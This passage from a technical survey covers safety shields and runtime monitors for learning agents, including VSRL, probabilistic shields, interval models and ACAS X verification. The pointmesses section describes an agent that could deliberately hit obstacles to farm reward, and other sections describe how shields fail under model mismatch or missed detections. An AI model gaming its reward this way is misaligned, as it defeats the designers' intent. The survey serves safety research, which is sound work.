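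The requirement that θ stay constant is also easy to violate. Suppose the train has established that θ is at least 0.95 and φ at most 0.05, and then rain reduces θ to 0.7. The software replaces a bound only when it finds a tighter one, so it keeps 0.95. At 20 m/s, the shield lets the train start braking as late as 222 metres before the stopping point. If φ is 0.05, the train slows at only 0.65 m/s² and passes the stopping point at 10.5 m/s. An engineer could instead let θ vary over time, with a limit on how fast it changes, as Feng and colleagues do with the slope. Old measurements would then gradually become less informative, but setting the limit would require knowing how quickly rain can weaken the brakes.

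The printed algorithm has no model monitor, so it would not detect the rain. Sensor noise would keep setting off an exact monitor like the one in Justified Speculative Control. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for noisy systems. It checks a learned function that scores how close a system is to danger. If the function is valid, this score should not rise on average from one step to the next. The monitor starts with an evidence value of 1 and multiplies it at each step by a factor above 1 if the danger score has risen and below 1 if it has fallen. It raises an alarm when the evidence value reaches 100. If the function is valid, the chance of a false alarm in an episode is at most 1%, however often the monitor checks.

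A similar test could compare the train's measured braking with its bounds, but evidence takes time to build up. If each step multiplied the evidence by 1.2, the alarm would come after 26 steps. With one step per second, the train in the rain would pass its stopping point after 15 seconds, before the alarm, unless it had braked earlier in the wet.

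## Agents that see through a camera: when the state must be read from images

The train's sensor was noisy, but it measured acceleration, which the shield could put straight into its formulas. A camera instead produces an image. A colour image of 240 by 320 pixels consists of 230,400 brightness values, and software has to estimate the distance to a stop sign from them. If the estimate is wrong, the monitor evaluates a correct formula with the wrong numbers.

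### From pixels to positions

*Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) explains why a policy that acts directly on images is harder to verify than a controller that receives positions and speeds. For such a controller, existing tools follow a set of states through the controller and the equations of motion, one step at a time. For a policy that receives images, the tool also needs every image the camera could take from any state in the set. The paper uses a model that generates the image from the physical state, so the result depends on how closely the generated images match real ones.

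Fulton and colleagues kept the positions and extracted them from the image. They tried this in the Atari game Road Runner, where a bird has to avoid a car and a coyote while picking up seed. Their system, FOSSIL, finds the car and the coyote by template matching, which means searching the screen for a stored picture of each. A monitor then checks the agent's actions against these positions. The policy is a neural network that receives the whole screen, so it can learn to collect seed without a template for it, and the designer only has to describe the objects that matter for safety.

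### Verifiably Safe Reinforcement Learning

In *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning*, Hunt, Fulton and colleagues (2021) developed this idea into Verifiably Safe Reinforcement Learning (VSRL), a method that works with any deep reinforcement learning algorithm.

Before the agent starts to learn, an engineer trains an object detector, which needs only one picture of each dangerous object and one of the background. A program pastes the objects onto the background in random places, rotates and flips them, and records their positions, so nobody has to label images. The detector is a small neural network that estimates, for each part of the image, the probability that an object of a given kind has its centre there, and it reports the peaks that exceed a threshold. Separately, the engineer verifies a model of the motion and the controller in KeYmaera X and derives a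 controller monitor from it, as for the cruise control.

At each step of learning:

1. The policy receives the whole image and proposes an action.
2. The detector extracts the positions of the dangerous objects.
3. The monitor checks whether the action is safe, given these positions.
4. If it is, the agent carries it out. If not, the software picks one of the safe actions at random, each with the same probability.

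Justified Speculative Control removes forbidden actions before the agent chooses, while VSRL replaces them afterwards. Suppose a robot's policy chooses "forward" with a probability of 60%, "left" with 30% and "right" with 10%, and an obstacle makes "forward" unsafe. VSRL splits the 60% equally between the two safe actions, so the robot goes left 60% of the time and right 40%. Restricting the choice to the safe actions and keeping the policy's ratio between them would give 75% and 25%. Hunt and colleagues avoid this because the actions would no longer come from the agent's learned distribution, which might interfere with training.

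They could also have replaced every unsafe action with the same safe one, such as braking. But according to *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2020), an earlier version of the paper, the agent could not then tell the unsafe action from its substitute, so it would have no reason to stop proposing the unsafe one. A random substitute makes the outcome less predictable, which will probably teach the agent to avoid the unsafe action.

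Several researchers have suggested teaching the agent by penalizing it for each blocked action. When Fulton and colleagues tried this with FOSSIL, the agent performed worse overall and still did not learn to keep away from unsafe states. They had more success with FOSSIL+, which found better limits on its actions by learning their effects itself. VSRL does not include this kind of learning, and Hunt and colleagues leave learning or repairing the model to future work.

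### Four assumptions and three theorems

VSRL rests on four assumptions:

- The detector places every dangerous object within a known distance ε of its true position.
- The agent starts in a safe state, and as long as it takes only safe actions, it always has at least one safe action left.
- The model of the motion is accurate.
- The model of the controller includes everything the agent can do.

As with the estimated position of the stop sign, the error bound becomes an extra safety margin. Suppose a car's software reads both the car's position and an obstacle's from the image, and each may be wrong by half a metre. The measured gap may then be wrong by a metre. A car that could accelerate 17.35 metres from a stop sign now needs a measured gap of 18.35 metres. (In the paper's own example, the gap has the wrong sign, so the car has already passed the obstacle and is driving away from it. Swapping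 the two positions fixes this.)

The first theorem guarantees that the agent stays safe throughout learning. Its exact conditions are stricter than the assumption about ε, because they require the *detected* positions to change as the model allows. A car that accelerates from 10 metres per second at 2 m/s² travels 5.25 metres in half a second. If the detector places it 0.4 metres too far forward at the start and 0.4 metres too far back at the end, it appears to have travelled only 4.45 metres, which the model rules out. The theorem then does not apply, even though both errors are within half a metre. For this car, a proof about the true positions solves the problem. If the guard holds with a metre to spare, it also holds for the true gap, so the proof works as long as the car may always brake.

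The other two theorems are about reward. They treat VSRL as a modified environment, in which an unsafe action has the same effect as a random safe one. The difference in reward between two policies in the modified environment equals the difference between the corresponding safe policies in the original. The best policy in the modified environment is also the best of the safe policies in the original. So the only reward an agent loses by learning with the monitor is what it could have earned through forbidden actions, which may include harmless ones if the margin is too cautious. The theorems do not guarantee that a learning algorithm will find the best policy.

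VSRL has no model monitor, so it would not notice a model mismatch.

### Results in four simple games

Hunt and colleagues compared VSRL with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common deep reinforcement learning algorithm, in four environments. VSRL used PPO with the detector and monitor added.

In "XO", the agent gains a point for each X it collects and loses a point for touching an O. The second environment is adaptive cruise control. In the third, "goal finding", the agent has to reach a green circle without touching any red ones.

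The fourth, "pointmesses", gives the agent an incentive to break the rules. The agent earns reward by cleaning up messes and should avoid obstacles. But when it hits an obstacle, a random number of new messes replace the obstacle. An agent that only maximizes reward could therefore hit obstacles on purpose and clean up the new messes.

The table gives the median of at least four training runs.

| Environment | Unsafe actions in training: PPO | Unsafe actions in training: VSRL | Final reward: PPO | Final reward: VSRL |
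|---|---|---|---|---|
| XO | 14,108 | 0 | 10 | 14.5 |
| Cruise control | 13,983 | 0 | 529 | 967 |
| Goal finding | 3,733 | 0 | 0.233 | 0.228 |
| Pointmesses | 3,819 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.225 |

The 2020 version has different figures for XO, with 7,500 unsafe actions for PPO and a reward of 10.5 for both agents. The other figures are the same.

VSRL took no unsafe actions in any environment, and in cruise control it also earned far more reward. In XO, the agent learned to collect Xs even though the object detector does not locate them, which shows the benefit of giving the policy the whole image.

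The pointmesses result is weaker evidence than it seems that VSRL avoids reward hacking, which is how Hunt and colleagues present it. The monitor did stop the agent from hitting obstacles. But PPO, which was free to hit them, ended with slightly less reward than VSRL, so it had not learned to gain extra reward by hitting them. Hunt and colleagues say both agents struggled with this task and with goal finding. A harder test would have used an agent that had already learned to exploit the obstacles.

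The tests were also easy for the detector. The games are two-dimensional, and the detector was trained on pictures of the same objects and backgrounds used in the tests. Except in XO, separate sensors supplied the agent's speed and heading, so the camera had to supply only positions.

### A missed object is not a small error

A bound on position errors, such as ε, does not cover an object that the detector misses. In VSRL, the detector misses an object whenever it estimates a probability below the threshold.

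Missing an obstacle in a single image can cause a collision. Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres per second, 15 metres from an obstacle, with brakes that slow it at 5 m/s². The guard would forbid it to accelerate, but if the detector misses the obstacle, the car may accelerate for half a second and reach 11 metres per second. It is then 9.75 metres from the obstacle and needs 12.1 metres to stop. Even if the detector works perfectly from then on, the car hits the obstacle at nearly 5 metres per second.

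Software that kept a record of the obstacle from the previous image could prevent this crash, but it would not help with an obstacle that the camera system had never detected. Fulton and colleagues list object permanence, the fact that things do not vanish from one moment to the next, among the properties that future tools should verify. They point out that verification tools for image-processing networks do not account for time.

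Hunt and colleagues acknowledge that there is no method for verifying that a detector's errors stay within ε, and no compelling evidence that such errors cover all the ways modern detectors fail. They defend the assumption by arguing that it captures one of the most common failures and that no safety guarantee is possible without some assumption about the vision system.

### Acting on every state the image could mean

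Later methods replace the single estimated position with a set of possible states. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) trains a neural network to estimate which true states could have produced the vision system's output. The controller then acts as if the most dangerous of these states were the real one. In principle, this can also cover missed objects. If the training data show that the detector often overlooks cars in fog, the possible states when no car is detected will include some with a car ahead, but the vehicle must then always be ready for one in fog.

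Miao and colleagues tested the method on simulated cruise control in rain and fog, with standard networks for detecting vehicles and lanes. The correction kept the car safe in 33 of the 45 scenarios in which the original system became unsafe, and trips took only 2.8% longer on average. They attribute the other 12 failures to errors in the learned sets, which did not always contain the true state. They describe their guarantees as "semi-formal".

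In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025) use conformal prediction to make the set contain the true state with a chosen probability, say 95%. This statistical method measures the network's errors on a separate collection of labelled images, then makes its sets just large enough to reach that probability. Their shield allows an action only if it is safe in every state in the set. They tested the shield on a simulated robot that steers along an airport taxiway by camera, with 15 possible combinations of position and heading.

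Raising the required probability made failures rarer, but it also enlarged the sets of states. Often no action was safe in every state in the set, so the robot got stuck. The 95% probability holds only if the robot meets the same mix of situations as in the labelled images, and the shield changes that mix by changing where the robot goes. Scarbro and colleagues leave a safety guarantee for the whole system to future work.

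In *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro and Mangal (2026) provide such a guarantee for systems with finitely many states and known motion. From labelled images, they count how often the vision system gives each answer in each true state, and turn the counts into ranges of probabilities. The ranges apply to each state separately, which avoids the problem with the mix of situations. The shield also combines past observations with each new one using Bayes' rule.

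In one of their examples, a system is in state 1 or state 2, and the probability of state 1 is between 0.4 and 0.6. The vision system then gives an answer that has a probability of 0.7 to 0.9 in state 1 and 0.2 to 0.4 in state 2. In the worst case, the new probability of state 1 is

(0.4 × 0.7) / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 0.54

and in the best case it is 0.87. If an action is safe only in state 1, the shield allows it when the required probability β is 0.5, but not when it is 0.6.

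Their theorem states that the system stays safe for H steps with probability at least βᴴ if the ranges contain the true probabilities and if, as in their tests, a safe action never leads to an unsafe state. This bound shrinks quickly as H grows. With β = 0.95, the highest value they tested, the guarantee for 20 steps of taxiing is only 36%. In simulation the aircraft did better, avoiding failure in 66% to 73% of runs, but it got stuck in about a third of them. A 99% guarantee over 20 steps would require β = 0.9995, and the shield would presumably block far more actions.

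The new shield was also only partly better than the older, conformal shield. In a direct comparison on the taxiway, with each shield at its safest setting, the conformal shield failed in 12.5% of runs and got stuck in 85.5%, so it almost never finished. The new shield finished 22% of runs but failed in 32%. Fog that did not appear in the labelled images could make either shield perform worse.

### Calculating the error from the shape of a sign

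Some recent methods give deterministic safety guarantees, but only if they are given a valid limit on the perception error. *VISION-SLS* (2026), for example, plans a path and a controller together. In a simulated driving test with laser readings instead of images, it was safe in every run, compared with 93% of runs for an earlier method.

Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry (2026), in *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models*, try to calculate the limit for flat objects of known shape, such as road signs and runway markings. From the shape of the sign and the optics of the camera, they compute the black-and-white image that the camera would take from any position. They use these images to train a network that estimates the camera's position, and they give this limit on its error:

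(δ + η)(L₁L₂ + 1) + e

Here δ is the greatest distance between two positions that produce the same image, η is the spacing between test positions, and e is the network's largest error at those positions. L₁ limits how fast the image can change as the camera moves, and L₂ limits how fast the network's estimate can change as the image changes.

They also prove that the software always detects a sign that is present. After estimating the position, the software generates images for a fine grid of positions within the error limit and looks for one that matches the camera's image.

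Both results have a gap as printed. In a black-and-white image, an arbitrarily small camera movement can flip a pixel, so no finite L₁ can exist unless the image never changes. A corrected proof would need to allow for the pixels along the edges of the sign, and the detector would have to accept approximate matches. The approach may still work in practice, since the errors in tests with a real camera and a slow-vehicle sign stayed within the calculated limit.

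Even with a corrected proof, the guarantee would hold only if the sign were fully visible and no more than a limited number of pixels were wrong. Santa Cruz and colleagues note that it does not cover a large object in front of the sign or a general change in the light. The method also requires knowing the object's exact shape in advance, which is reasonable for a stop sign, but nobody can compute every image that a pedestrian might produce.

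## Worlds with finitely many states: shields computed from a Markov model

The proofs about cars and trains required someone to find an invariant. When a model has finitely many states, a computer can instead find the safe actions by exhaustive search. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) used such a search to build shields for learning agents. The method needs a safety rule and a simplified description of the environment, and treats the environment as an opponent in a game.

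### A game against the environment

Their running example is a hot water tank that holds 100 litres. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, and between 0 and 1 litre per second flows out. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. The agent should learn to save energy within these rules.

The software translates the rules into a safety automaton, a small machine that tracks events and enters an error state as soon as something breaks a rule. A second automaton, the abstraction, describes how the water level can change. It contains no probabilities and, like the earlier models, must include every change that can really happen, though it may also include some that can't.

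Together, the two automata form a game with 602 states. At each turn, the environment can make any change the abstraction allows, and the controller picks a valve setting. The controller loses if the safety automaton enters its error state. The winning region is the set of states from which the controller can avoid the error state forever, whatever the environment does. The shield allows an action only if the next state is certain to be in this region.

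An open valve can add 6 litres in three seconds, so the shield forbids opening it above 93 litres. With the valve closed, the tank can lose 3 litres in that time, so when the water is low, the shield keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres. The search finds both limits automatically. The winning region is in effect an invariant, like the car's stopping condition, because a controller that starts inside it can always stay inside.

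Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the agent never breaks the rules as long as the abstraction is accurate. They also prove that the shield blocks an action only if some environment that fits the abstraction could then force a violation, whatever the agent did afterwards.

### A small grid by hand

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) explains the search using the example of a drone flying among buildings in a south-west wind. In a small grid of this kind, the drone flies one cell north or east at each step, unless the wind pushes it diagonally to the north-east. A building (#) fills the southern part of column 5, and the drone is safe once it reaches row E.

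```
     1   2   3   4   5
E    .   .   .   .   .
D    .   .   .   .   #
C    .   .   .   1   #
B    .   .   2   1   #
A    .   3   2   1   #
```

The search works backwards from the building, and each number is the round in which it marks a cell as dangerous. In 4A, 4B and 4C, flying east hits the building and flying north may end there too, so the search marks these cells in the first round. In the second round it marks 3A and 3B, where either action may lead to a marked cell. In the third it marks 2A, from which the wind could carry the drone through 3B and 4C into the building.

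A fourth round finds nothing new, so the search stops. In 1A, the shield lets the drone fly north but not east, even though the building is still four columns away. The search time grows only in proportion to the size of the game.

### Filtering the choices or correcting them

A preemptive shield filters the agent's choices before it picks one, as Justified Speculative Control does, and a post-posed shield corrects the choice afterwards, as VSRL does. According to Könighofer and colleagues, a post-posed shield is easier to add to an existing algorithm, but it can lead the agent to credit a reward to the wrong action.

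Alshiekh and colleagues reduce this problem by letting the agent rank several actions, so that the shield can carry out the highest-ranked safe one. The agent can receive a penalty for its rejected choices or credit them with the reward the replacement earned. In both cases the shield has to stay on after training, because the agent may still prefer unsafe actions.

They tested the method on two grids, a simulated car, the water tank and the Atari game Seaquest. For the grids, the car and the tank, computing a shield took two seconds or less. The unshielded car was still crashing into walls at the end of training, while the car with a shield and no penalties never crashed and learned faster. In Seaquest, where a submarine must surface before its oxygen runs out, the shield prevented all violations without changing the score.

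The type of correction affected the reward. In the larger grid, only the agent that ranked three actions and received no penalties found the best route. Both grids had exact abstractions, so the results do not show what happens when an abstraction is wrong.

### Accepting a small risk

A shield with an absolute guarantee treats a very rare gust like a frequent one, and it has no safe action for a drone that starts in 2A. If the wind diverts the drone with a known probability, the model becomes a Markov decision process, and a model checker can calculate the risk of each action. If that probability is 10% and the drone makes the safest choices after its first move, the risks of a crash are as follows.

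| Cell | Risk if it flies north | Risk if it flies east |
|---|---|---|
| 2B | 0 | 0.9% |
| 2A | 0.1% | 2.6% |
| 3A | 2.8% | 26.3% |
| 4A | 27.1% | 100% |

From 4A the drone has to fly north three times without the wind diverting it, which has a probability of 0.9³, or 72.9%. From 3A it crashes only if the wind diverts it at least twice in three moves.

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, compare each action with the safest one available. Their shield allows action a if

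δ × risk(a) ≤ risk of the safest action

where δ is between 0 and 1. With δ = 1 only the safest actions pass, and with δ = 0 every action does. The rule is relative because in some states every action is risky, and a fixed limit might leave the agent with none.

The grid shows a weakness of this rule. With δ = 0.25, the drone in 4A may fly straight into the building, because a quarter of 100% is less than 27.1%. In 2B, the same shield forbids flying east, even though the risk is only 0.9%, because flying north has no risk.

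A fixed limit can work if the shield has a fallback. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents TempestPy, a software library whose shields allow every action with a risk below a chosen limit. If there is no such action, they allow only the least risky one. With a limit of 5%, the drone could fly east from 2A but not from 3A, and in 4A it would have to fly north.

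### Ghosts in a maze

Jansen and colleagues tested their shield on the game Pac-Man, in which the player collects dots in a maze while avoiding ghosts. They watched the ghosts in small mazes and counted how often each ghost took each path for each approximate position of the player. These frequencies became the probabilities in the model. The shield looked ten steps ahead, and the agent trained for 300 games.

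| Maze and number of ghosts | Average score without / with shield | Games won without / with shield | Time to compute the shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7, one | −360 / 535 | 4% / 84% | 10 minutes |
| 17 × 6, two | −196 / 254 | 4% / 40% | 18 minutes |
| 17 × 10, three | −221 / −41 | 1% / 7% | 1 hour |
| 27 × 25, four | −129 / 340 | 0 / 0 | 5.5 hours |

The shield raised the score in every maze, but it did not keep the player safe. With three ghosts, the shielded agent still lost 93% of its games. Jansen and colleagues explain that ten steps are too few to keep several ghosts from surrounding the player. The unshielded agent was a simple learner that could not look ahead and hardly ever won, so much of the gain probably comes from the shield's lookahead.

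In a second test, a forklift collected packages in a warehouse it shared with other vehicles. Shielding only its decisions at the eight crossings nearest the exit raised its success rate from 16% to 71%.

### How small risks add up

Both kinds of probabilistic shield compute the risk of an action on the assumption that the agent will make the safest choices afterwards. But the shield may allow another risky action at the next step. Könighofer and colleagues give an example with four steps and a limit of 10% on the total risk. At each step the agent can take action A, which is harmless, or action B, which fails with probability 10%. Each B is within the limit on its own, but an agent that takes B every time fails with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%.

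*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that no shield that observes only the agent's past and present choices can solve this problem completely. Suppose a coin toss sends the agent to one of two rooms, each with a harmless action and a fatal one, and the total risk must not exceed 50%. A policy that takes the fatal action only in the first room is within the limit, as is one that takes it only in the second. A shield that allows both policies also allows a third that takes the fatal action in both rooms, so that the agent always dies. The shield can't rule out only the third policy because it observes what the agent does in one room, but not what the agent would have done in the other.

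Heck and colleagues therefore build shields that keep the total risk within the limit but interfere with some safe policies. Their online shield at first allows only the safest actions. After each episode, it adds the choices the agent wanted to make if the worst policy it would then allow is still within the limit. In their tests, it was much more permissive than other shields with the same guarantee, but it may need a large record of past choices.

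*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) requires the agent to plan its risks. The agent starts with a violation budget, which is the total probability of failure it is allowed. Before each step, it assigns a budget to every state that might come next. The average of these budgets, weighted by each state's probability, must not exceed the current budget, and a failed state's budget counts as 100%.

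In the four-step example, the agent starts with a budget of 10%. If it takes B, the possible failure uses 0.1 × 100%, the whole budget, so it must take A from then on. In the coin-toss example, the agent must decide before the toss which room gets the budget. The shield can then allow either safe policy while blocking the fatal combination.

### Three slips in a hundred trials

All these calculations need probabilities, which somebody usually has to estimate. Suppose a robot slipped 3 times in 100 trials. The estimated slip rate is 3%, and the chance of taking 20 steps without a slip is 0.97²⁰, or 54%. But the true rate may be higher. After k slips in n trials, Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper limit of

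k/n + √(ln(2/α) / 2n)

where α is the permitted chance that the true rate lies outside the interval. For 95% confidence, α is 0.05 and the limit is 3% + 13.6% = 16.6%. The guaranteed chance of 20 steps without a slip is then only 0.834²⁰, or about 3%. With 10,000 trials and the same share of slips, the upper limit falls to 4.4% and the guarantee rises to 41%.

The Clopper–Pearson interval, which Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use, improves the guarantee considerably. It is calculated directly from the probabilities of the possible counts. For 3 slips in 100, its upper limit on the slip probability is about 8.5%, which guarantees at least a 17% chance of 20 steps without a slip. For 300 slips in 10,000, the guaranteed chance is about 51%.

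A real model has many unknown probabilities, and all the intervals must hold simultaneously. For 95% confidence in a model with 1,000 unknown probabilities, each interval can have only a 0.005% chance of error. Hoeffding's upper limit on the slip probability, given 3 slips in 100, then rises to 26%.

These differences can change what a shield allows. If the wind diverted the drone in 3 of 100 trials, flying north from 3A has an estimated crash risk of 0.26%. If the probability of diversion is instead 16.6%, the upper end of the interval, the risk is 7.3%. A shield with a 5% risk limit would let the drone enter 3A if it used the estimate, but might keep it out if it used the interval.

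### Building shields from intervals

An interval MDP is a Markov decision process in which each probability is known only to lie within an interval. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues compute their violation budgets for such a model by assuming the worst probabilities that the intervals allow. If all the true probabilities lie within their intervals, every policy that the shield allows keeps its total risk within the limit. The guarantee therefore holds with the same confidence as the intervals.

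They compared this shield with one that treated the estimated probabilities as exact, using two versions each of a media-streaming task, Pac-Man and a grid with bombs. Each shield used up to 20,000 samples for each state-action pair, and the intervals had an overall confidence of 95%. With small and medium samples, the shield based on estimates often exceeded the permitted risk while earning high rewards. The interval shield stayed within the limit.

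This caution reduced reward when data were scarce. In a slippery version of Pac-Man, the smallest samples gave intervals so wide that no shield could meet the limit. As the samples grew, the reward approached that of a shield using the true probabilities. The evidence on safety is limited because each evaluation covered only 15 episodes, although the results are averages over three training runs. An agent that failed in one episode out of ten would have about a 21% chance of completing 15 episodes without failing.

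The larger difficulty is collecting the samples. The grid with bombs has 225 cells and five actions, so 20,000 samples for each combination make 22.5 million in total. A simulator can place the agent next to a bomb as often as necessary, but a real robot would have to take those risks itself, without the shield that later protects it while it learns its policy.

Counting can't prove that an event is impossible, either. A robot that never slipped backwards in 100 trials might still do so later. The method therefore needs either a list of which events are possible or an assumption that every possible event has at least some minimum probability.

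*Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) uses intervals for a monitor that raises an alarm instead of blocking actions. The monitor observes the state only indirectly. For example, a landing aircraft has only noisy camera data about the vehicles near the runway. The monitor reports the highest risk under any model within the intervals, given the observations so far.

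In a test with two robots and 1,001 states, a monitor based on point estimates underestimated the risk for almost half of the observation sequences, while the interval monitor almost always overestimated it. On a similar model with 2,161 states, the interval monitor took 20 milliseconds per estimate instead of 1.8.

Its intervals offer a weaker guarantee than those of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues. They start out very wide, and each batch of data moves their ends towards the observed frequency. How fast they narrow depends on the strength, a setting that specifies how many samples the starting interval counts for. If 3 of 100 samples are slips and the starting interval is 0.1% to 99.9%, a strength of 10 gives a new interval of 2.7% to 11.8%, while a strength of 20 gives 2.5% to 19.2%. The intervals converge on the true probabilities as the data grow without limit, but with any finite amount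 of data they have no stated confidence level.

### Too many states

Each detail added to a model multiplies the number of states, a problem known as state explosion. Five characters in a maze with 250 squares can occupy about 10¹² combinations of positions. If the maze also contains 126 dots, each either present or eaten, the number of states rises to about 10⁵⁰.

These are roughly the sizes that Jansen and colleagues give for one of their mazes. Their shield ignores the dots, which affect the score but not the player's safety. It also looks only ten steps ahead, so it can leave out distant ghosts and analyze each situation separately. The largest maze still required 269,426 runs of the model checker.

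One of their shortcuts can underestimate the danger. They calculate the risk from each ghost separately and combine the results as if the risks were independent. Suppose the player is in a corridor with a ghost approaching from each end. The player could escape either ghost alone by running the other way, so each separate risk may be close to zero, but the player cannot escape both.

Könighofer and colleagues report that the best methods can handle billions of states, but warn that real applications may need far more. A model with 10 continuous variables, each divided into only 100 steps, would have 10²⁰ states. The stop-sign proof, by contrast, covers infinitely many positions and speeds at once. TempestPy has to list every state, which Pranger and Könighofer say restricts it to small models. In tests by Skurka and colleagues, the run on the largest model, with 21,520 states, did not finish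 within 12 hours. On the next largest, with 10,760 states, the monitors' risk estimates were far from the true values.

### An abstraction that leaves something out

Removing details makes the search possible, but the shield is then only as good as the choice of which details to remove. Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for such a model their method's main downside, but argue that it is unavoidable because nothing else can determine which actions are unsafe.

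Their shield also handles model mismatch badly. In the game, the controller wins if the environment does something that the abstraction rules out. In the water tank, the shield allows every action from then on, much as µ-learning does once its list of models is empty. If the open valve actually lets in 2.5 litres per second, and the agent opens it at 93 litres while no water is flowing out, the tank overflows within three seconds. Even if the shield detects before then that the water is rising too fast, it only stops restricting the agent.

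Pranger and Könighofer avoid such errors in their test environments by generating the model automatically from the environment's definition. In one, an agent must cross slippery tiles beside lava, with a 10% chance of slipping. Shields with risk limits of 1% and 0.1% kept the number of falls small, while the unshielded agent kept falling into the lava throughout training. For any other environment, users have to write both the model and a function that converts the agent's observations into the model's states. A mistake in either would make the shield's calculations apply to the wrong situation.

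Skurka and colleagues withheld some variables from the learner to test the effect of missing details. In a snakes-and-ladders game, the interval monitor underestimated the risk for a significant number of observation sequences. More data would not necessarily have corrected this, because their convergence theorem applies only when the learned model has the same states as the real system.

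## Aircraft collision avoidance: checking computed advice against a proved safe region

If engineers know the probabilities in a Markov decision process, a computer can calculate the best policy from them without trial and error. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) used this approach for ACAS X, a system that advises pilots when another aircraft comes dangerously close. The policy's tables cover hundreds of billions of situations, too many for anyone to read. To check whether the advice is safe, researchers wrote a second model of the two aircraft, proved which advice is safe in that model, and compared the tables with that advice.

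### A policy computed in advance

ACAS X succeeds TCAS, a warning system the FAA began to develop in the 1970s after a series of mid-air collisions. Both systems give only vertical advice, such as "do not climb" or "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more", and the pilot carries it out. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) describes how ACAS X chooses among 16 such advisories and "clear of conflict", which means no action is necessary. The system should prevent near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. These limits define a flat cylinder around the aircraft, which the researchers call a puck, that no other aircraft (the "intruder") should enter.

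A state in the Markov model consists of the intruder's relative height, distance, closing speed and direction, the vertical speeds of both aircraft, and the advisory already in force. The model gives probabilities for how the aircraft will climb, descend or turn, with and without an advisory. A near-collision has a large negative reward, and each advisory has a small one because pilots will not accept a system that constantly interrupts them.

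With R and P known, dynamic programming computes a score for each advisory a in each state s:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, a′)

The sum is over the possible next states s′, and the maximum is over the advisories available there. Q means the same as in the cruise-control experiment, except that it has no discount factor here. The simulated car had to estimate Q from experience, including crashes, while here the computer calculates it by working backwards from the end of the encounter, where the outcome is known. This is the limiting case of reinforcement learning, in which the agent already has a complete model of its environment.

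The scores depend on how the designers weigh safety against interruptions. Suppose they deduct 10,000 points for a near-collision and 1 point for an advisory. The system then issues an advisory only if doing so lowers the probability of a near-collision by more than one in 10,000.

The FAA's technical standard for ACAS Xa, the version for ordinary crewed aircraft, took effect in February 2020. *Collision Avoidance Systems* (Maggard, 2023), an FAA presentation, reported that the agency had not yet certified any equipment under the standard. US operating rules already accepted ACAS Xa then, but European rules did not. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, which is not a regulator, Europe approved the system in March 2025, and it is now replacing TCAS on commercial aircraft. ACAS Xa withholds alerts close to the ground. The House Armed Services Committee's *ALERT Act* (2026),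 a US bill, directs the FAA to study whether the system could give them at lower altitudes.

### A second model of the same encounter

The tables divide the state space into more than 29 million regions, too many for a direct proof. Analyzing the Markov model would be easier, but the results would depend on that model's assumptions, and the analysis would have to be repeated for every new version. Jeannin and colleagues therefore wrote a separate hybrid program, in which the aircraft move continuously and there are no probabilities.

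In the simplest case, the aircraft meet head-on, the intruder flies level, and the pilot responds immediately. Let r be the horizontal distance between the aircraft, c their closing speed, h the intruder's height above the pilot's own aircraft, and v the vertical speed of the pilot's aircraft. An advisory to climb sets a target u for v, and the pilot accelerates upwards at a rate of at least A until the aircraft reaches it. With shortened names, and for advisories of this kind only, the model is:

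```
c ≥ 0  ∧  A > 0  ∧  Safe(r, h, v, u)   →
[{ { ?true  ∪  { u := ∗; ?Safe(r, h, v, u) } };
   a := ∗;
   { r′ = −c, h′ = −v, v′ = a  &  v ≥ u ∨ a ≥ A }
}*]  |r| > 500 ∨ |h| > 100
```

The assignment u := ∗ picks any value, so the system may keep its present advisory or switch to any other that passes the test Safe. The pilot may choose any acceleration that complies with the advisory. The claim is that the intruder never enters the puck.

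To find a suitable test, Jeannin and colleagues consider the laziest pilot who still complies. If v starts below u, this pilot's aircraft gains the following height in t seconds:

- vt + At²/2, until it reaches the target at t = (u − v)/A
- ut − (u − v)²/(2A), from then on

Every other compliant pilot is at or above this height. The advisory is therefore safe if, at every future moment, the intruder is either more than 500 feet away horizontally or more than 100 feet below this lowest path. KeYmaera X proved that the model's claim holds with this test.

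The test still refers to every future moment, which makes it slow to evaluate billions of times. Jeannin and colleagues also derived an equivalent set of inequalities without time in them. If the pilot will reach the target before the intruder is within 500 feet, and u is not negative, the condition is

h < u(r − 500)/c − (u − v)²/(2A) − 100

Suppose both aircraft are level at the same height and closing at 800 feet per second. The advisory is to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second, and A is a quarter of gravity, about 8 ft/s². The inequality then holds when r is more than 4,950 feet, so the advisory is safe if it comes at least 6.2 seconds before the aircraft would meet.

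A second version of the model allows for the pilot's reaction time. If the pilot takes three seconds to respond and may accelerate downwards at a third of gravity in the meantime, the necessary distance rises to about 14,100 feet. Most of the increase comes from the downward acceleration, since a pilot who flew level for those three seconds would need only 7,350 feet.

The model also covers aircraft that do not meet head-on, as long as both fly straight when seen from above. If they would pass 300 feet apart horizontally, the encounter is equivalent to a head-on one with a puck radius of 400 feet instead of 500.

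### Where the tables and the proof disagree

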